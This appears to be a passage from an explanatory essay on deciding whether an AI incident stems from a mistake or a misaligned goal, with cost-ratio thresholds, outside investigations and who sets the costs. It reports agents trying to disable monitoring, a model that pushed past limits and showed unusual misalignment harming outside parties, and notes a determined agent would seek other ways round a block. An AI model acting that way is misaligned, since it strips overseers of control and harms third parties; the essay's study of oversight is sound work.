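Developers still have to decide what to do with the model. Suppose that wrongly treating a mistake as a different goal does 1 unit of harm, perhaps through delays and unnecessary restrictions, and that wrongly treating a different goal as a mistake does 20 units. Let *q* be the probability that the model has a different goal.

- Treating the incident as a different goal has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *q*).
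- Treating it as a mistake has an expected cost of 20 × *q*.
- The first is cheaper when 1 − *q* < 20*q*, which means *q* > 1/21, or about 5%.

At exactly that threshold, we would expect 21 such incidents to include 20 mistakes and one different goal. Treating them all as different goals would raise 20 false alarms, and treating them all as mistakes would miss one different goal, which we count as being as bad as 20 false alarms. For A7, only the most favorable result in our earlier table, a 0.96 probability of a mistake, would be high enough for a verdict of mistake.

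A developer that sees a 10% probability that an incident came from a different goal can restrict the model while saying publicly that the incident was probably a mistake. Avoiding a stronger public claim matters because, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out, a pattern of sensational claims makes people less likely to believe a true one later.

The threshold also depends on the measure. If withdrawing a model unnecessarily does 10 units of harm instead of 1, and failing to withdraw it when necessary still does 20, the threshold rises to 10/30, or about 33%. So at a probability of 10%, a developer should add the less harmful restrictions and keep the model in use. OpenAI did something like this in October. Zorz reports that the company updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, while admitting that it couldn't explain them. Such a block may be enough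 to stop a confused agent, but an agent that means to evade monitoring will look for another way.

### Who sets the costs

The 20 in this calculation is a judgment about how bad an undetected goal would be. False alarms slow a developer's releases and make its products less useful, while much of the harm from a missed goal falls on others, such as Hugging Face or the companies that installed Mythos 5's package. A developer that counts only its own losses might therefore put the ratio at 2 to 1 and do nothing until the probability passed 33%. Someone whose systems were at risk might put it at 100 to 1 and want action at 1%.

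Anthropic described a decision like this in its training of Mythos 5. It made two versions of the model, one with early training exercises meant to teach it to accept failure instead of pushing past limits. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. The company now says that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The evidence at the time was weak, so the choice depended largely on how much usability the company would give up to guard against a problem it wasn't sure it had.

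The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind serious incidents, or at least to review the companies' own investigations. But outside investigations can be only partly independent. OpenAI set the scope of METR's July investigation and could redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that the wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its judgment calls in drafting the report. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

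Outside investigators can estimate the probability that a system has a different goal, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. People who could be harmed should have a say in that decision. Developers should publish the ratio they use before an incident, because if they choose it afterwards, they can pick whichever number lets them keep the model running.
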